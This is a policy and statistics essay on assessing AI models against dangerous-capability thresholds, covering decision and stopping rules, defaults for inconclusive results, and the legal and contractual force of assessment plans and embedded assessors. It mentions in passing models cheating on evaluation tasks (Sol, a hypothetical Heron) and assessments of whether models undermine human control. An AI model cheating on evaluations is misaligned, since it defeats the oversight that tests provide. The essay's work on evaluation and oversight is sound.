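Suppose the standards body adds a harder set of hacking tasks to Heron's assessment, with a threshold of 20%. Heron attempts 200 tasks once each and solves 30, so its score is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 10.7% to 20.6%. A rule based only on the estimate would clear Heron, but a rule based on the upper end of the interval would not. If Heron instead solved 60 tasks out of 400, its score would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 11.8% to 18.8% and both rules would clear it.

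The estimate alone is a poor basis for a decision near the threshold. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of how factories approve production processes, shows that a rule that only compares the estimate with the threshold approves about half the time when the true value is exactly at the threshold. A larger sample doesn't change this. If the rule instead requires the upper end of a 95% interval to be below the threshold, the chance of wrongly clearing a model exactly at the threshold is about 2.5%.

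The stricter rule often fails to clear models that are actually below the threshold. The table shows which results lead to each verdict and how often Heron would be cleared if its true solve rate were 15%.

| Tasks attempted | Cleared | Inconclusive | Exceeded | Chance of clearing a model at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0–28 solved | 29–51 | 52 or more | 39% |
| 400 | 0–64 solved | 65–95 | 96 or more | 74% |
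| 1,000 | 0–175 solved | 176–224 | 225 or more | 99% |

The plan must also name the formula for the interval, because a company that chose it after counting the successes could choose the verdict. The figures above use Wilson's method, a standard choice for percentages. The simplest textbook formula puts the upper end for 30 successes in 200 at 19.95%, which would clear Heron. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), a test of software that relies on a small language model, uses a decision rule that was sealed beforehand. That rule applies an exact method with a one-sided 95% bound, which gives about 19.8% and would also clear Heron.

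The plan also needs a rule for disputed attempts. Suppose Heron solves 60 of 400 tasks honestly and cheats on another 30. Counting the 30 as failures gives 15%, which clears Heron. Discarding them gives 16.2% and counting them as successes gives 22.5%, both inconclusive. The plan could require all three calculations and allow a model to be cleared only if it passes under all three. Under that rule, METR's three figures for Sol would have triggered a response agreed in advance, at least for any threshold between 11 and 270 hours.

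*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests AI models on Australian clinical policy, shows how a three-way rule works. Developers want a high score on this test. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. The pass mark of 95% lies within that interval, so the verdict is "undecided". If the model kept scoring at the same rate, it would take about 350 questions to show that it is below the pass mark.

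The benchmark's creators raised its pass mark from 90% after they knew the results of an earlier version. They disclose this and note that the change made it easier to conclude that models fail. The verdict is undecided under either mark. They also applied the rule by hand, because 38 results were missing and their software does not give a verdict when any result is missing.

### Looking at the data more than once

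*Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) distinguishes a decision rule, which determines what to conclude, from a *stopping rule*, which determines when to stop collecting data. If the plan contains only a decision rule, a company that responds to an inconclusive result by testing more can continue until it gets the conclusion it wants.

Suppose Heron's true solve rate is exactly 20%. The company calculates a 95% interval after every 200 tasks, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as an interval excludes 20%. Each check has a 5% chance of a false verdict. Over five checks, the chance rises to about 14%, which is less than the sum because the checks share data. The chance of wrongly clearing Heron is half that, about 7%, almost three times the 2.5% the rule was supposed to allow. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem in 1969, and recent work on testing AI models, such as *Anytime-Valid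 Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026), still cites them.

Medical trials often include planned early looks, so that researchers can stop if a treatment is clearly working or harmful. Researchers keep the total error at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. Pocock's design uses the same standard every time, a significance level of about 1.6% at each of five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design is extremely strict at first and relaxes almost to the ordinary standard by the end. The table applies both designs to Heron and gives the highest number of solved tasks that would still clear Heron.

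| Tasks attempted so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 26 | 14 |
| 400 | 64 | 60 | 54 |
| 600 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| 800 | 137 | 132 | 134 |
| 1,000 | 175 | 169 | 174 |

A model exactly on the threshold should solve 40 tasks in every 200. In the O'Brien–Fleming column, Heron is cleared only if its total is at least 26 below that model's expected total so far. If Heron keeps solving 15% of tasks, Pocock's design just clears it after 400 tasks and O'Brien–Fleming after 600. I expect regulators to prefer O'Brien–Fleming because it makes a lucky early clearance very unlikely and has almost no drawback if the test runs to the end.

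Both designs need a fixed schedule, but AI tests often stop for unplanned reasons. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) mentions budgets running out and providers withdrawing a model, and uses a method that stays valid whenever the test stops. The method can be pictured as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that Heron will fail each task, at odds that would be fair for a model exactly on the 20% threshold. If Heron's true success rate is 20% or more, the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The assessor can therefore clear Heron as soon as the gambler's total reaches $20, however often it has checked the results. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same principle to produce confidence intervals for language models. This flexibility usually requires some more testing than a schedule that suits the data.

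All of these methods assume that each task adds fresh evidence, so the standards body would have to write new tasks instead of repeating the same 200.

A plan also needs a maximum number of tasks, because some results would take far too long to resolve. The assessor needs about 470 tasks for an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 15%, but about 12,400 if the true rate is 19%.

Very low thresholds are even harder to test against. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* requires at least 59 trials with no failures to support its main claim, enough to show a failure rate below 5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% this way would take about 3,000 trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that for sufficiently rare harms, no practical number of failure-free trials is informative, and that the decision must then rest on other kinds of evidence.

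### Four defaults for the inconclusive zone

How cautious a rule should be depends on what its mistakes cost. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), another manufacturing study, gives a formula for this. If wrongly approving something costs λ times as much as wrongly rejecting it, one should approve only if the estimated chance of being wrong is at most

1 / (1 + λ)

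Using only the estimate means accepting a 50% chance, and so treating the two mistakes as equally bad (λ = 1). Using the upper end of a 95% interval means accepting a 2.5% chance, which corresponds to λ = 39. For a model that might help someone attack a power grid, 39 may be too low. Nobody can calculate the ratio precisely, but stating it in the plan would at least let others criticise the judgement.

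The formula sets the width of the inconclusive zone. The plan must also say what happens to a model that lands in it.

The company could *proceed* as if the model were cleared. This does no harm if the model is safe, but it lets the company benefit from running a bad test. If a version of Heron truly solves 30% of the harder tasks, a test with 200 tasks would show that it exceeds the 20% threshold about nine times in ten. A test with 20 tasks would do so less than a quarter of the time, and nearly all the other results would be inconclusive. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies a three-way rule to the laser sensors in self-driving cars, warns that an undetermined result "can hide an exceeded limit".

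*Applying the safeguards* reverses the incentive, because an ambiguous result now burdens the developer and gives it a reason to run a larger and cleaner test. It also causes false alarms. A model with a true rate of 15% would get unnecessary safeguards about 61% of the time after 200 tasks and 26% after 400. Those safeguards use computing power and block some legitimate work, such as security research. But unlike an attack, they can be undone after a better test.

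*Testing more* is the natural choice when the ambiguity comes from chance, but it doesn't settle whether staff or customers can use the model in the meantime. It also doesn't resolve disputes about how to interpret the results. If METR had run each of Sol's tasks 60 times instead of six, it would still have had to decide how to count the cheating.

*Referring the result to an assessor* suits that kind of dispute better. But it causes delay and relies on another party's discretion, and the assessor may also be unable to tell what the result means. No assessor clearly has this job today. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, but stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also warned readers not to treat its evaluation of Sol as formal oversight.

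A combination seems best. The safeguards apply as soon as a result is inconclusive, and the developer may then test more, up to the planned maximum. If the results are still inconclusive, the assessor decides by a set date, and the safeguards stay if it cannot reach a decision. The main risk is that a developer will skip difficult tests and apply the safeguards straight away. That may be acceptable for a single threshold, but the developer would then not know how close the model was to the next one.

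### What developers do, and what their policies promise

In practice, developers have often chosen caution. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards although it had not established that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes similar caution in its handling of Astra.

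The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 only partly settled how to treat ambiguous results. It allowed the company to keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. An ambiguous result would presumably fail that test, so the default was cautious, but the policy did not put a number on "sufficiently far".

Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Explaining the change, it wrote that thresholds set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for others to act.

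According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3 instead lists, for each threshold, what the company plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. In that version, Anthropic says it cannot unconditionally commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

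Anthropic had published three more versions by the end of May 2026, according to its list of versions, and the last one revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision is understandable in a young field, but an assessment plan should name the version of the policy that applies, because a threshold that can change between the test and the decision does not limit the developer.

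Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership decides how to treat an unclear result. Both companies' policies therefore give more detail about what happens once a model crosses a threshold than about how much evidence would show that it has or hasn't crossed it.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Failing to decide in advance how to treat ambiguous results is riskiest when the evidence is a matter of opinion. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had done about as well as possible on most of the relevant automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

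Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined how the company had reached that result. Five participants had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR wrote in its original review that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and dropped the point from an updated version.

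METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It objected that following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could bias the result downwards. The survey's wording could also have biased it downwards. Staff read in the title and opening that the survey would help rule the higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

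The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 49% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. Sixteen such answers could not show that the risk was very low. The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agree, up to about 17% of their colleagues could plausibly disagree.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Much of the additional evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

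An advance rule would probably not have changed the final judgement about Opus 4.6, but it would have changed what Anthropic could say about the survey. Suppose Anthropic had committed in advance to count a missing answer as a failure to rule out the capability, to include all 16 people in any follow-up, and to call the survey inconclusive if it had more than two dissenting first answers. It had five, so Anthropic would have had to report an inconclusive survey and look for better evidence before release.

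Writing the rule might have helped even more than applying it. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, recommends working out first which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Asking this about the survey would have shown that no combination of answers could establish a very low risk. Anthropic could then have added an option for a chance below 1%, as METR later recommended.

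### Results that nobody foresaw

The main objection to advance rules is that the most important results may be of a kind that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. METR had a rule for cheating, but it was of little use once cheating became so common that it determined the score. Anthropic had thresholds but could not tell whether its models had crossed them. A developer that followed a rigid rule in such a case might confidently announce the wrong answer.

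This is a good argument against rules that force every result into "cleared" or "exceeded", but a rule that also allows "inconclusive" can accommodate surprises. The plan can state that a result is inconclusive if an event the plan does not cover could plausibly change the verdict. This requires deciding in advance who bears the burden of a surprise, but not predicting what it will be. METR could still have explained why it distrusted its figures for Sol and drawn on other evidence, while the default determined which safeguards applied in the meantime.

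The assessor should decide whether an event counts as a surprise and give its reasons in writing, because a developer would have an incentive to dismiss inconvenient surprises as irrelevant. The assessor would also need a way to discount trivial oddities, or nearly every assessment of a complicated model would be inconclusive.

Ambiguous results may be hard to avoid. In its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. If tests keep falling behind the models, the default for inconclusive results will determine the outcome in more cases than the threshold does. In that case, developers and regulators should put at least as much work into choosing the default as they now put into defining the threshold.

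## What makes a plan or an assessor's choice binding?

A registered plan, an assessor's right to pick the checkpoint and a default for inconclusive results all achieve little if Heron's developer can ignore them without consequences. Laws and contracts can impose consequences, but most existing ones regulate what a developer publishes and leave it free to make the choices within the test.

### Europe's code and the Commission's powers

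The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models.

The Code comes closer to requiring a fixed decision rule than to requiring any of the other three measures. A developer must define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests. Heron's developer would therefore have to write down a threshold and a margin, but it could choose the size of the margin. The Code also does not specify what should happen if a confidence interval includes the threshold.

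The Code also requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (Appendix 3.5, quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The company picks the evaluator, and it can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one already assessed or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

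Under Appendix 3.4, testers should receive access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days as a guide to adequate testing time. METR had half that for its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. An assessor could use these provisions to ask for a version of Heron that doesn't refuse, but not for a list of all 40 checkpoints. The Code does not require a developer to register its assessment plan or to prove that the tested model is the deployed one.

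The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf and fine a provider that refuses them access.

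No American state law discussed below gives a public body both of those powers. But the Commission's power to test is meant for investigations, not routine assessments before release. It applies when the Commission can't tell from a company's documents whether the company has complied, or when it is investigating a serious EU-wide risk. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Commission has no right to test a model that only its staff use.

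### American states enforce the developer's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they assess models against those thresholds, and how they use third parties. The law does not set the thresholds or require an outside test, but a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

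A company could therefore make Heron's plan legally binding by including it in its framework. If the company then dropped the 12 crashed attempts that the plan counted as successes, it would be breaking the law.

But SB 53 gives developers little reason to be so precise. A promise to handle crashed attempts "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to repeat them exactly once. The developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company that expected a bad result could change the rule before getting it.

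New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties make failures easier to learn about, but they do not determine how developers test their models.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). These audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could discover a broken promise that the public would miss. But the audit covers compliance with the law, so the auditor could approve Heron's developer without testing Heron. The developer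 also chooses the auditor.

| Instrument | Registered plan | Assessor's choice of model and settings | Proof of identity | Fixed decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Omitted | Outside tests usually required, but no right to pick a checkpoint | Omitted | Required in outline, with a safety margin |
| Commission's powers | Omitted | The Commission can test a model or appoint experts | Omitted | Omitted |
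| California, SB 53 | Permitted, and enforceable if it is in the framework | The developer describes its use of third parties | Permitted | Thresholds required, but no rule for unclear results |
| New York, RAISE Act | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Permitted | The developer describes its use of third parties; compliance audits from 2028 | Permitted | Permitted |

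### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Private agreements go further than these laws in some respects. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded assessors*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work.

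Six METR employees have desks, equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories the two sides defined beforehand, but it also decides which information belongs in those categories.

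The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic show how important that last power is. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust.

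Despite these redactions, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold. The reported terms are still incomplete for a dangerous capability test, because they cover access and publication but not who picks the checkpoint and the harness.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei with a pledge to give independent researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

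| Assessor | What it examines | Who sets the limits | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI fixes the run and the access; METR sets priorities within them | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI provides selected models and checkpoints | Two reports, subject to redaction |
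| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on each request for more access | Findings on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Some lessons; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to delay publication or make redactions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

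The limit on Transluce is more serious. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about it. If an internal version of Heron solved 70% of the hacking tasks and the released version solved 50%, then under the same terms the public would learn only the 50% result. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but outsiders could not tell whether it should have acted.

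Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they fall short of the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the current limits may be temporary.

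All four agreements concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None would require OpenAI to let an assessor choose the version or settings for a hacking or biology test. The clause giving METR access to checkpoints from a training run comes closest, and it could also be useful in a dangerous capability assessment.

### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for assessors. At the first, an assessor can send a model questions and read its answers, but knows little else about it. At the second, the assessor gets deeper access and substantial information about the model. At the third, the assessor can examine the model's internals and gets comprehensive information.

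At the first level, an assessor could choose the harness for Heron but would have to take the company's word for which version it was testing. If it also had the reasoning traces and a version that doesn't refuse, it could work out why attempts failed. At the third level, it could also calculate the hash of the weights. But even with complete access to one model, an assessor could not tell whether the company has a stronger one.

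*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of the whole company deserves. The last column below applies them to Heron.

| Level | Basis for the auditor's conclusions | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | How the version it received performed |
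| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of the company | Whether that version matches company records of what staff and customers use |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and practices | Whether the records themselves are likely to be complete |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | That the company did not hide a stronger version |

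In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's access at Anthropic has probably moved beyond AAL-1 since then. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no assessor can promise that a developer has disclosed every checkpoint.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, not just check those a company has selected. Each finding would list the conditions under which it remains valid and would lapse automatically if they no longer held. Hashes and attestations could be used to check those conditions. If Heron's attested weights changed after the audit, the finding would lapse without anyone having to prove that the new version was more dangerous.

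### Scheduled and unannounced assessments

An assessor's right to choose is worth less if the developer decides when the assessor can use it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between assessments done when the developer wants one, at regular intervals, after a particular event, and without notice at a time the assessor chooses.

A developer that chooses when it is assessed can wait until it has nothing awkward to show. Regular dates prevent that but give the developer time to prepare, for example by moving its strongest model out of use for a week. An event such as a new model or a serious incident is a sensible trigger, provided the developer can't decide alone whether it has occurred. Unannounced assessments are the hardest to prepare for but also the most disruptive, and an outside assessor who arrives without accounts or equipment may spend the first days getting them.

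Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest regular reviews of flexible length. A permanent team could also make surprise requests with little extra work, because it would already have accounts and know the systems.

It would still need a contract clause obliging the developer to comply. The terms Charnock and colleagues recommend would support such a clause. They say the developer should give assessors any additional information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the assessors.

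Inspectors in some other industries have stronger rights. Charnock and colleagues cite on-site inspections in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Under the American nuclear rule they cite, a plant's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The law gives the inspector the right to be there, and the plant cannot withdraw it after an unfavourable report.

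### What weakens an assessor

METR has no such protection. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote this in September, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence against the charge that METR would be too friendly. But the disagreement doesn't answer the point about authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement and METR could do little except tell the public.

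Assessors are short of people and time. In METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, one person tested some of the company's monitoring systems for three weeks, and still found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. When METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI that summer, their staff had six days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, the staff could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

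A developer can also influence who does the work. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are good reasons for screening, but the need for approval might also discourage an assessor from proposing its most combative researcher. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report Mowshowitz mentions, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. He compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work for OpenAI.

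Funding can also affect an assessor's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could relieve the shortage of staff, but a firm that invests so much in a service with few possible clients has a strong reason not to upset the first one. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded assessors should see or how they should report it.

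### Paying and assigning assessors differently

The usual proposed remedy for these conflicts of interest is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. Developers would instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator would assign an assessor to each model, perhaps at random.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant,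 and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment or pooled pay achieved alone. Measuring pollution is also better understood than measuring whether a model could help with a cyberattack, so an auditor's mistakes are easier to catch. Still, Heron's developer would have the same incentive as those factories to get a result just below a threshold.

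AI has far fewer qualified assessors than Gujarat had pollution auditors. If only three teams can test a model for biological dangers, and one of them built the test while another works for a competitor, a lottery will not offer much choice. Brundage and colleagues also propose less drastic steps. Assessors would disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for easy terms, and wait before moving to or from an AI company. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. A nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

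Publication needs its own protection. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessor would control the text, and the developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board and, if that failed, to a government body. These rules would improve on Anthropic's arrangement only if someone other than the developer settled disputes over what counts as sensitive. A regulator could read the unredacted report and settle those disputes without making anything public.

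These reforms would make an assessor's judgement more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough to check. That lack of precision is easier to fix for dangerous capabilities, because a registered plan like Heron's is a precise claim.

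### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable concerns about being bound in these ways. An outsider who works in the building will see more than someone who tests a model over the internet, including information that is irrelevant to the assessment but could be very valuable to a competitor. Developers may also worry that an assessor will uncover misconduct, or that a court will order the assessor to hand over what it knows.

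Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site also makes some access safer, because the company controls the room and equipment. They suggest that developers vet assessors, supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take off the premises. Contracts could set out how to handle a court order, and standard templates would save each company from negotiating every term itself.

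These are good arguments for controlling what an assessor takes away and publishes, but they do little to justify letting the developer choose the checkpoint. An assessor who is already inside the company with permission to test its models learns hardly any more trade secrets by testing the eleventh checkpoint instead of the twelfth.

A better objection is that the assessor's choices could cause long delays. Twenty business days is four weeks, and if the assessor chooses a new version after every training update, the developer might never finish. A contract could avoid this by limiting how many versions the assessor can choose for each release and how long it can spend on them. The developer would then know the longest possible delay in advance, but not which versions the assessor would choose.

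### When a developer breaks its plan or says no

If Heron's developer voluntarily registers its plan and then departs from it, the only likely penalty is embarrassment, unless the plan is part of a contract or a legally binding framework. Even embarrassment requires someone to compare the plan with the results. Unlike a medical researcher, the developer also doesn't depend on a journal that could reject its work.

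If the plan is in the company's framework under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. Even for the smallest of them, that maximum is less than a day's revenue, so breaking the plan once could be cheaper than delaying a launch by a week. The European maximum, 3% of annual worldwide turnover, equals about 11 days' revenue. But the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the AI Act, and departing from a private plan would not by itself prove that.

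A company faces even weaker consequences for refusing an assessor's request. If OpenAI refuses a request from Transluce, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain the limits on its work. These rights matter because in METR's earlier pilot a company could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. But they don't oblige OpenAI to hand over the model. Only the Commission can fine a company for refusing access, and only when carrying out an evaluation under the Act.

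Governments could discourage refusals without new inspectors. Brundage and colleagues suggest building audit requirements into public procurement, especially in areas such as health and defence, so a company that refused an audit could lose government contracts. A regulator could also make the decision rule cover refusals. If Heron's developer withheld a checkpoint that the assessor had chosen, the result would count as inconclusive, and the expensive safeguards would apply until the developer handed over the checkpoint.
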